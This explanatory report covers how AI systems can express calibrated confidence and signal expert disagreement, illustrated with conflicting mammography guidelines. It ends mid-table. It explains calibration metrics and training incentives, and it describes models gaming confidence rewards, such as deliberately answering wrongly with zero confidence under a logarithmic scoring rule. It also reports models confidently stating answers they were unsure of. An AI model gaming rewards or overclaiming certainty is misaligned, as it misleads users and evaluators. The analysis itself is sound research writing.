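# How AI systems can tell users how sure an answer is and whether experts agree on it

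## What is calibrated confidence, and how does an uncertain answer differ from a contested one?

People ask AI systems for facts and for recommendations, such as whether to take a supplement or when to have a medical test. Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time. Someone who plans to act on an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right and whether informed people agree on it. Everyday English blurs the two, since "it is uncertain" can mean that the speaker does not know or that experts disagree.

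A question is settled when the relevant experts and the evidence largely agree. It is contested when informed people disagree because of the evidence, its interpretation or their values. Many practical questions are partly settled and partly contested. For example, a woman at average risk of breast cancer might ask whether she should have routine mammograms, and from what age. Expert bodies largely agree that she should have them between ages 50 and 74. The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026) advises one every two years. The *Final Recommendation Statement* (2024) of the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), a panel independent of the government, covers the same ages. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care's draft *Breast Cancer (Update)* (2024) suggests a mammogram every two or three years.

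The three bodies give different advice for women in their forties. The USPSTF recommends starting mammograms at 40. The Canadian panel suggests no systematic screening before 50, but would offer mammograms to any woman who still wants them after hearing the benefits and harms. The ACP asks doctors to discuss the decision with patients, because harms such as false alarms and unnecessary treatment may outweigh the uncertain benefits. Other groups give 45 as the starting age, as Neergaard (2026) reported in *When should you get a mammogram?* for the Associated Press.

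If an AI system says, with equal confidence for every age, that women should have a mammogram every two years from 40 to 74, the answer does little harm to a woman of 62. But it doesn't tell a woman of 42 that two other expert bodies would have asked her to weigh the decision first. If the system instead hedges throughout, saying that guidelines vary and she should see her doctor, the answer suits the younger woman better. The older woman, however, may conclude that the benefits and harms of regular screening at her age are evenly balanced, which is not the view of any of the three bodies.

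### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is the certainty an answer expresses in numbers, labels or words. Internal confidence is the system's certainty by some other measure, such as the probability it assigns to the words it produces, or how often it gives the same answer to a repeated question. The two can differ. A model may write "I am 95% sure" about an answer it gives in only 11 of 20 tries.

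Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. If a system is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of all answers:

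error = sum over groups of (share of answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

A hypothetical system answers 100 questions, 50 at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%. It gets 35 of the first group right (70%) and 30 of the second (60%). The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the first group and 0 for the second, so the error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

A system that gives the same 100 answers but attaches "65%" to every one has a calibration error of zero, because 65 of the 100 are right. Yet its confidence scores don't help the user decide which answers to doubt. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this case, and *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a less accurate model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% on every question.

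To catch the problem, researchers also measure discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so it reflects both calibration and discrimination; lower is better. The table applies all three measures to the same 100 answers. Its last row shows the first system with its "90%" relabelled as "70%".

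| Confidence the system attaches | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on half, 60% on half | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 65% on everything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 70% on half, 60% on half | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |

Relabelling removed the calibration error but did not change discrimination. Calibration is generally easier to fix, because a developer can correct a system that is overconfident by a steady amount, while relabelling cannot create a distinction that the confidence figures never contained. A system can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that neither property implies the other. For example, a system that gave 99% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would separate them perfectly but be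 far too confident in the wrong ones.

Two confidence signals can be about equally well calibrated but differ in how well they sort answers into more and less accurate groups. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence, the agreement among its repeated answers, and a signal from inside the network. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, too close to tell apart, although the three signals covered partly different questions. But agreement among answers scored more than twice as high as stated confidence on a measure of how well each signal sorted the answers.

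Even a confidence estimate with good discrimination can mislead someone who has one question and one answer. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and tested an estimate based only on how hard each question was. The estimate had a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.83. It would usefully warn a user off hard questions, but it would give a right and a wrong answer to the same question the same confidence score.

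Average calibration scores can also hide weak spots. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that return a label with a probability instead of prose, found one with a calibration error of 0.045 across its Portuguese test but 0.312 on the part about dates and times. Some of the difference is an artefact, because small groups push this measure upward. Another model got only 6 of 819 answers wrong when its confidence was 97% or more, but the confidence score would not have warned a user who received one of those six.

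### Ignorance in the model, disagreement in the world

A low confidence figure can mean that the model lacks knowledge, or it can reflect the question itself. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) separated these causes with 539 sets of matched questions. Each set included a question with one right answer, one with several ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without asking what the user meant. Across five models and 16 ways of measuring uncertainty, having several right answers made models look less sure than they should have, because they spread their probability over all of those answers. Vague wording made them look surer than they should have. Multiple right answers affected stated confidence most, lowering its score for ranking answers by quality from 0.61 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

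Consistency across repeated answers can also mislead. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) distinguishes the number of correct answers a question has from the number a given model can produce, and finds that larger models tend to produce more. A weaker model that can produce only one of four correct answers may repeat it every time and look certain.

All those questions had right answers that a judge could check. Contested questions pose a different kind of difficulty, which can arise whether or not the model is sure. The table uses real questions and invented model behaviour.

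| | Settled question | Contested question |
|---|---|---|
| **Model sure** | Should a woman of 60 at average risk have regular mammograms? The model answers yes on every try. A plain yes serves her well. | Should she start at 40? The model answers yes on every try. A plain yes hides the dispute. |
| **Model unsure** | On what date did the ACP publish its 2026 guidance? The model learned from older text and guesses. The user can look it up: 17 April. | Should women with dense breasts also have an MRI scan? The answers swing between yes and no. The ACP advises against it and the USPSTF finds the evidence insufficient, so the user needs their reasons. |

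The top right cell is the most troublesome, because nothing in the model's behaviour warns the user. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) found a commercial model whose answers often fall in this cell. The model gives the probability that an online comment is toxic, and Yadav compared its output on 142,658 comments with the share of human raters who had called each one toxic. The model's confidence had essentially no correlation with how much the raters disagreed (−0.04). When it gave a probability of 97%, on average only 49% of raters agreed. Repeated runs gave almost identical figures, so this was not noise.

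Other models' stated confidence does reflect disagreement to some degree. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small models on educational scoring, and all three stated lower confidence where human raters had split than where the raters agreed. Claude Haiku's confidence fell from 91% to 83%, GPT Nano's from 82% to 77%, and Gemini Lite's from 99% to 98%. But a user could not tell from the number alone whether raters had disagreed, since Claude Haiku's 83% on split cases was higher than GPT Nano's 82% on unanimous ones.

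"70% confident" describes how likely an answer is to be right, not how many experts agree with it. Every meteorologist in a city may agree that the chance of rain is 70%. Or 70% of the specialists in a field may be nearly certain of one theory while the other 30% are nearly certain of its rival. The screening guidelines show that panels can agree on a recommendation but differ in how certain they are. The US and Canadian panels both favour mammograms from age 50 to 74, but the US panel (the USPSTF) has "moderate certainty" in its conclusion, while the Canadian panel rates the certainty behind its own as "very low".

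Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that treating contested answers as merely uncertain can make calibration scores misleading. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, and often disagreed. They considered an ideal predictor that reproduces the human split on every pair, for instance 60% for one label, 30% for another and 10% for the third. Its top choice always matches the majority, so the usual scoring counts it as right every time, but its confidence in that choice averages only about 75% because people were divided. This gives it a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. To score well, it would have to misreport how divided people are. Baan and colleagues propose comparing the predicted and human splits item by item, which makes sense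 when the goal is to predict the split.

Checking calibration means counting how often a system's answers were right. Where informed people accept no answer as the right one, nobody can make that count, and a probability of being right has no clear meaning. Yadav makes the same point about a comment that half the raters call toxic, where the even split reflects a conflict of values rather than a 50% chance of error. Confidence figures can still apply to factual claims about a contested question. "The USPSTF recommends starting at 40" is true or false, and so is "American medical bodies disagree about screening in the forties", which a system can be 98% confident of. The number of deaths that earlier screening prevents also has a true value, even if no one knows it precisely. But the bare instruction "start at 40" has no probability of being right in so far as it depends on what a particular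 woman cares about.

### Why informed people disagree

Sometimes the evidence is thin or conflicting. The USPSTF found no randomised trial designed to compare starting ages for breast cancer screening. In older trials that compared screening with no screening, screened women aged 39 to 49 had 8% fewer breast cancer deaths, with a margin of error from 25% fewer to 2% more. The panel therefore relied on computer models, which estimated that starting at 40 instead of 50 would avert 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime of screening. Better studies could narrow this part of the dispute.

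Experts can also read the same evidence differently. The ACP drew on the systematic reviews behind the USPSTF's decision, along with Canadian and European ones, and, as NEJM Clinician notes, reaffirmed 50 as the starting age. The Canadian panel ran its own reviews on whether screening works, but to compare schedules it graded the US evidence by its own criteria, one of its members told MDedge. The room for such differences varies by field. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,367 scientists, policy experts, students and graduates, asking among other things whether two equally well-informed experts could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data. On a seven-point scale of agreement, astrophysicists who study cosmic rays averaged 4.8 about their own field, while climate scientists averaged 3.6 about theirs, which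 is slight disagreement.

Some questions also depend on values. A woman who has a mammogram every year for ten years has a 50% to 60% chance of at least one false alarm, according to BIDMC's *ACP Updates Guidance on Breast Cancer Screening for Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Women*. No trial can determine how many false alarms a small reduction in her risk of dying is worth to her. So the ACP guidance, *Screening for Breast Cancer in Asymptomatic, Average-Risk Adult Females* (Qaseem, Harrod and colleagues, 2026), recommends that doctors discuss "values and preferences" with women in their forties. The Canadian panel's review of patients' preferences suggested that most women in their forties may not think the benefits outweigh the harms, and that most women from 50 to 74 may, though preferences varied considerably in both groups.

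These causes are hard to separate in practice, because values can influence what looks like a reading of the evidence. The Canadian panel, with patients and outside experts, decided in advance that a difference smaller than 1 death per 1,000 women over ten years would not count as important. Trials of women in their forties showed 0.13 fewer deaths from all causes per 1,000, so the panel wrote that screening may make "little to no difference". Someone with a lower threshold would describe the same figure differently. An AI system that reports only the panel's conclusion doesn't tell users that it depends on this threshold.

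### Contested among whom

Whether a question is contested depends on who is asked. In *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017) define contention as the chance that two people drawn at random from a given population hold conflicting views, rescaled so that an even split scores 1. When there are two camps, contention is four times the product of their shares. In polls from 2014, 98% of the members of a large American scientific association said that humans and other living things have evolved, so contention among them was 0.08 or less. Among US adults, 31% said that living things have always existed in their present form. If everyone else took the opposite view, contention among adults was about 0.86. Contention over climate change was also low among the scientists and high among the public. The scientists polled came from every discipline, so the figures describe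 scientists in general, not climate specialists.

Beebe and colleagues asked climate scientists, students and graduates how much climate scientists disagree about climate change, on a scale from 0 (no disagreement) to 3 (a great deal). The scientists put it at 1.2, students at 1.7 and graduates at 1.6. The scientists were also more likely to say that the disagreement was about policy rather than the science. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists and two universities, so the exact size of the gap matters less than its direction. An AI system that called climate change "controversial" would be accurate about the American public but would mislead a user who had asked about the science.

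Choosing which experts to count does not always end the argument. The ASCO Post's *ACP Issues Controversial New Breast Cancer Screening Guidelines* includes a reply from two radiology societies that want yearly mammograms from age 40. They write that most experts oppose later or less frequent screening, and they ask the ACP to defer to specialists in diagnosing and treating breast cancer. The question looks much closer to settled if only those specialists count than if general physicians and the preventive care panels count too. The reply also disputes the two-year interval for women over 50, which had looked settled.

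### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is a user's reported belief that a system is accurate or dependable. Reliance is whether the user adopts the answer or acts on it. A person may rate a chatbot as untrustworthy but follow its advice because there is no time to check, or rate it highly and still check with a clinic. Overreliance means adopting a wrong answer, or treating an answer as settled when the question is contested.

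Systems should therefore aim to help users judge when to rely on an answer, rather than to increase trust for its own sake. A user who acts on every answer from the 100-answer system acts on 35 wrong ones, while a user who ignores them all loses 65 right ones. If every answer carries the same "65%", the user can't tell which ones to rely on. If the confidence scores perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, the user could keep the 65 and check the rest.

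On a contested question, the 42-year-old woman can reasonably rely on an AI system for accurate information about who recommends what, their reasons, and the size of the benefits and harms. If she books a mammogram only because the system gave 40 as the correct age, she has relied on it too much, even if she would have made the same choice after hearing the other side.

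## How do AI systems work out how sure they are, and why do they often sound surer?

A confidence score can help users decide which answers to rely on only if the system has an estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers mainly get this estimate by reading the probabilities a model assigns to its words, asking it to state its confidence as a number, asking it to grade its finished answer, or collecting several answers to the same question and measuring how much they agree.

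The question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" can illustrate all four. The capital is Dodoma, but the largest city is Dar es Salaam, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) quotes a model that was "confident" the capital was Dar es Salaam. The confidence figures below for this question are invented.

### Four ways to estimate confidence

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Suppose a model gives "Dar" 70%, then "es" and "Salaam" 99% each. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.70 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 69%. Longer answers tend to have lower products, so researchers often use an average per token instead, as *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does. That average (a geometric mean) is 88% here, because the last two tokens follow almost automatically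 from the first and raise it. Token probabilities also measure confidence in a particular wording. A model may split its probability between "Dar es Salaam" and "It's Dar es Salaam", so the probability of either wording understates the model's confidence in the city.

Later stages of training can distort these probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its answers, and less well afterwards. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide the raw scores behind GPT-4o's probabilities by 4.1 to make those probabilities match its accuracy. When there are two possible answers,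 this correction lowers a probability of 99% to 75%.

A simpler method is to ask the model, which might reply "Dar es Salaam, 95% confident". This works even with commercial systems that hide their token probabilities. But the model generates "95%" the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may just be wording it habitually uses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did.

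Researchers can also show the model its finished answer and ask how likely it is to be correct, a method called P(True). The model then treats "Dar es Salaam" as a claim to check and might lower its figure to 80%, but it checks the claim with the same knowledge that produced the mistake.

The last method is to ask the question several times. Suppose ten tries give "Dar es Salaam" four times, "It's Dar es Salaam" three times, "Dar es Salaam, on the coast" once, and "Dodoma" twice. If a program compares the exact wording, the most common answer has only 40% support. If it groups the answers by meaning, Dar es Salaam has 80%. Semantic entropy turns the groups into a single measure of uncertainty:

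entropy = − sum over meanings of (share of answers) × log₂(share of answers)

The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. For these ten answers it is 0.72, compared with 1.85 if each wording counts separately. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten answers of "Dar es Salaam" would also have an entropy of zero.

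### How the methods compare

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested three of these methods on the same 99 trivia questions, using two recent commercial models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured agreement by checking whether three further answers matched the original.

| Confidence signal | DeepSeek calibration error | DeepSeek AUROC | Sonnet calibration error | Sonnet AUROC |
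|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.029 | 0.956 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Grading the finished answer | 0.133 | 0.920 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.064 | 0.765 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Asking a model to give its confidence as a number worked well, and agreement among its repeated answers was the worst at separating right answers from wrong ones. For four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three extra answers repeated the mistake. Agreement among different models can mislead in the same way, and it is an even weaker sign that experts agree.

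With only 17 errors in all, small differences in the table mean little. The agreement score is also coarse, because with three extra answers it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In the comparison of confidence signals described earlier, the order was reversed, and agreement sorted answers much better than stated confidence did. No method is reliably best, so developers have to test them on their own model and questions.

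The wording of a question about confidence also affects the figure a system gives. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and reworded the question about its correctness in two ways, one of which asked for the chance that the answer was wrong. The confidence figures moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% cut-off, so a system that flags answers below 80% would have treated them differently because of the wording alone.

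Errors in a test can make an AI system look overconfident. Automatic marking rejected some correct answers, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". After Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and dropped one disputed question, DeepSeek's measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% and Sonnet's from 88% to 92%.

In longer answers, each claim needs its own confidence figure. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each, and compared the claims with Wikipedia articles. The average confidence was 92% for claims that the articles supported and 83% for claims that they contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, but a confidence of 83% would not have deterred a reader from trusting them.

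### Do the words match the internal confidence?

A model's estimate of how sure it is does not automatically appear in its answer. Unless a developer adds a separate step, the model generates "probably" or "certainly" the same way it generates any other word, and often it uses neither. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine models from 2023 multiple-choice questions without asking for confidence, only about one answer in twenty expressed any certainty or doubt. Across prompts that asked for reasoning, a statement of certainty, or both, 20% of answers had confident phrases and 14% had hedges. The confident answers were wrong 47% of the time and the hedged ones 68%, so the wording was somewhat informative, but confident phrases were a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

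A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them consistently. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was nearly sure, for example, users could learn to allow for that. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models are this consistent in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They asked each model to hedge when unsure. They measured its internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and calculating the share that did not contradict the sentence. They then averaged this share over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

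Within one set of questions, the average internal confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind new sentences using that hedge fairly well, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different set, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had worked out how much confidence "probably" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could be far off on another.

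Different hedges also reflected similar levels of confidence. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, average confidence typically varied between hedges by only 8% of its mean. Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order of confidence across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from sentences with no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left those sentences out. A user can therefore learn more from whether such a model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

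Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and that working can sound more or less decisive than their internal confidence warrants. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) studied seven openly available models on mathematics, science, law and other reasoning tasks. They used another model to rate how decisive each step of the working sounded, from 0 to 1, then compared this with internal confidence and scored the match as 1 minus the gap. The two reasoning models they tested most fully averaged 0.66 to 0.78, depending on how the researchers measured internal confidence, which means a typical gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.35.

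A model's wording can match its internal confidence even if the model is poorly calibrated. On a set of very hard expert questions, the wording of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.68 for decisiveness, close to its internal confidence of 0.65 to 0.73. That confidence was far too high, because the model got only 6% of the questions right.

Training on worked reasoning can also make a model sound less sure than it is. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the trained version's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46 because it wrote more hesitations and self-corrections. Its internal confidence, measured from activity inside the network, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The match between decisiveness and internal confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.53. Asking reasoning models to express their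 uncertainty faithfully made almost no difference on average.

These scores depend heavily on how internal confidence is measured. For the same pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. A claim that a model "says what it believes" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure was used.

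### Do models use their internal confidence?

Models use internal confidence when they decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. With the option, it declined 57% of them and answered 69% of the rest correctly, compared with 64% of the full set. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with an effect about ten times larger than that of a question's difficulty or subject matter. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

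To test whether confidence caused the decision to answer or decline, Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They compared activity inside the network on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as the experiment allowed, and 7% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it did answer changed much less, from 59% to 54%.

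This is good evidence that confidence affects behaviour, but the intervention may also have changed how strongly the model favoured declining to answer, because the researchers chose the high-confidence and low-confidence questions partly on that basis. They attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how readily the model declined at a given level of confidence.

The prompt also matters. The researchers told models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had an answer. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B declined only 4% of the time, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. In the other four models, stated confidence helped predict when a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. The two measures of confidence were only weakly correlated (0.3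 to 0.4). A model may therefore have several partly independent signals of doubt, and a single number or hedge cannot convey them all.

### Why models overclaim

AI systems often sound surer than they should partly because they are trained on human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between pairs of answers, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that score highly. Zhou and colleagues tested one such reward model on questions about capital cities, varying only how the reply was phrased. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies with confident phrases 0.82 and replies with hedges −1.86. Training a model to maximize these scores would teach it to avoid hedges even when doubt was justified.

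The human choices used to train the reward model showed a much weaker bias against hedging than its scores did. In the training datasets, hedges appeared in 4.5% of the answers people chose and 5.0% of those they rejected. People also did not favour confident phrases over plain statements. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the original models used more hedges than confident phrases, while the versions trained on human feedback used more confident phrases than hedges.

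Those models are now old, but later research has reached similar conclusions. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2023 and 2025 which found that preference training can further inflate models' stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that rewarding a model only for correct answers often makes its calibration worse as well, because the reward does not penalise guessing.

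Zhao and colleagues also looked for the parts of a model that inflate its stated confidence. They had two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answer factual questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. Then they replaced each wrong answer with the right one and asked for the rating again. In some cases, the rating fell. For example, a model might give 95 to its own wrong answer, "Dar es Salaam", but only 40 to the correct one, "Dodoma". They compared the network's activity with the wrong and right answers and traced the inflated ratings to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. About eight of the ten most important components were the same across different sets of questions.

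Damping these components while the model rated itself greatly reduced the calibration error. On one set of questions, the error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 in Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Llama. The gains were smaller on a multiple-choice exam. In Llama, the settings with the lowest calibration error also had a worse Brier score than a milder setting (0.161 against 0.146). Strong damping probably removed some of the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers, bringing the model closer to giving every answer the same rating.

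The components responded to the answer the model had chosen, largely regardless of whether it was correct. This may explain how a model can contain useful information about its own accuracy and still report high confidence. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the components came from the later stages of training, but the study doesn't show this because it tested only models that had completed those stages.

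### Why guessing pays, and how to change that

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models encourages them to overclaim. Some errors are hard to avoid. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least 20% of questions about birthdays wrong. The model could say "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

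When a test scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", guessing can only raise a model's score. Suppose a model knows 60 answers on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it answers "I don't know" to the rest and about 70 if it guesses. Developers who want a high leaderboard rank will prefer the model that guesses, even though it would give a user about 30 wrong answers.

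Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated openly in the test's instructions. The test sets a confidence threshold t, such as 0.75. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, leaving p > t. The model therefore does best by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold.

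For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper itself gives 2, which is a slip).

| Chance of being right | Average score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 − 0.40 × 3 = −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.60 | Answer |

On the 100-question test, the model that guesses would now get 70 − 30 × 3 = −20 points, while the one that answers "I don't know" would keep its 60.

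A penalty for wrong answers changes when a model should answer, but the model still needs a sound estimate of its chance of being right. A model that gives Dar es Salaam a 69% chance will decline to answer, while one that gives it 95% will answer wrongly and lose three points. Models also do not follow stated thresholds exactly. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o with 80% confidence was as likely to decline as to answer when the instructions set the threshold at only 46%. Like a calibration score, the scheme works only for questions with an agreed answer.

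Some tests already penalise wrong answers. AA-Omniscience (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, scored from −100 to 100. A model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0, which matches a penalty of one point for each wrong answer, or t = 0.5.

### Training models to state their confidence accurately

A threshold produces only two responses, an answer or a refusal. To train a model to give an accurate figure, developers use a proper scoring rule, which gives the best average score to someone who reports their true confidence. The Brier score is one example. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the average penalty is

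p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model controls only q in this expression, and the penalty is smallest when q = p.

Damani and colleagues use this in a method called RLCR. The model works through a problem, gives an answer and states its confidence. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. The table shows the reward for an answer that is 70% likely to be right.

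| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 | 0.43 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.40 |

If the reward counted only correctness, a model with a 70% chance of being right would average 0.70 whatever confidence it stated. With RLCR, its average reward is highest when it states 70%. A model that accurately states its chance of being right, p, gets an average reward of p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

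This reward is closely related to Kalai and colleagues' penalty. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state a confidence and counts the model as answering at every threshold below that figure. If the rewards are suitably scaled and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average reward across thresholds equals the RLCR reward. In effect, a model trained this way learns to serve users with any tolerance for error.

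Some other proper scoring rules can backfire when developers combine them with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic rule has no limit on its penalty, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains how a model could exploit this. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right and says so. Its average reward is 0.5 for correctness minus a logarithmic penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence, it gets a higher reward of 0. Under the Brier rule, the honest attempt gets 0.25 on average, while the deliberate wrong answer still gets 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found models gaming some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

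Developers can also apply scoring rules without reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) adjusts the probabilities a model gives to each possible confidence figure. A model that is right on 70% of questions of a certain kind scores best by putting all its probability on "70". *RL-ARC* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. For long answers, researchers have developed "linguistic calibration", which Meyer and colleagues describe as training a model to express uncertainty in ways that help readers make later decisions.

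Another approach edits the model's answer without changing the model. Yeh and colleagues start with an estimate of confidence, based on how sure a sentence sounds to readers, on token probabilities, or on repeated answers. They correct that estimate using past answers whose accuracy they know. They then choose from a list the hedges that best match the corrected estimate, and a second model uses those hedges to rewrite the sentence. For example, "The capital is Dar es Salaam" might sound 95% sure, but if answers like it are right only 60% of the time, it could become "It's probably Dar es Salaam".

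The correction reduced calibration error by up to 58% in tests on five models and three sets of questions. However, Yeh and colleagues used language models to judge how confident each hedge sounds, and people vary widely in how they read words such as "probably". The correction, like the relabelling described earlier, can improve calibration but not discrimination.

Recent commercial models still overclaim. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1, when asked factual questions without access to sources, declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net accuracy score was slightly lower. If that score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were wrong at least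 as often as they were right. With a threshold of 75%, they would have lost the model far more points than they gained.

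## Can AI systems recognise a contested question, and do they say so?

A penalty for wrong answers can make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", but not more likely to mention a dispute. To tell users that informed people disagree, a system first has to detect the disagreement, either in what it learned during training or in documents it looks up.

### What a system would have to detect

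Many AI systems search for documents before they answer. Documents that contradict each other are the most obvious sign of a dispute, but they often differ even when nobody disagrees. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, searched the web for whether coral snakes live in Africa. One page placed them there, referring to the Old World species, while another placed coral snakes in the southern United States. Two pages on whether the Florida panther was close to extinction differed because one described a later recovery.

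Research papers can conflict in similar ways. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence on a biomedical question into four states. The table gives an example of each from the paper.

| State of the evidence | Question | What the studies report | What the user needs to hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | How is the drug interferon associated with a low white cell count? | Interferon is linked to low counts, and adding a second drug reduces the risk | Both findings together |
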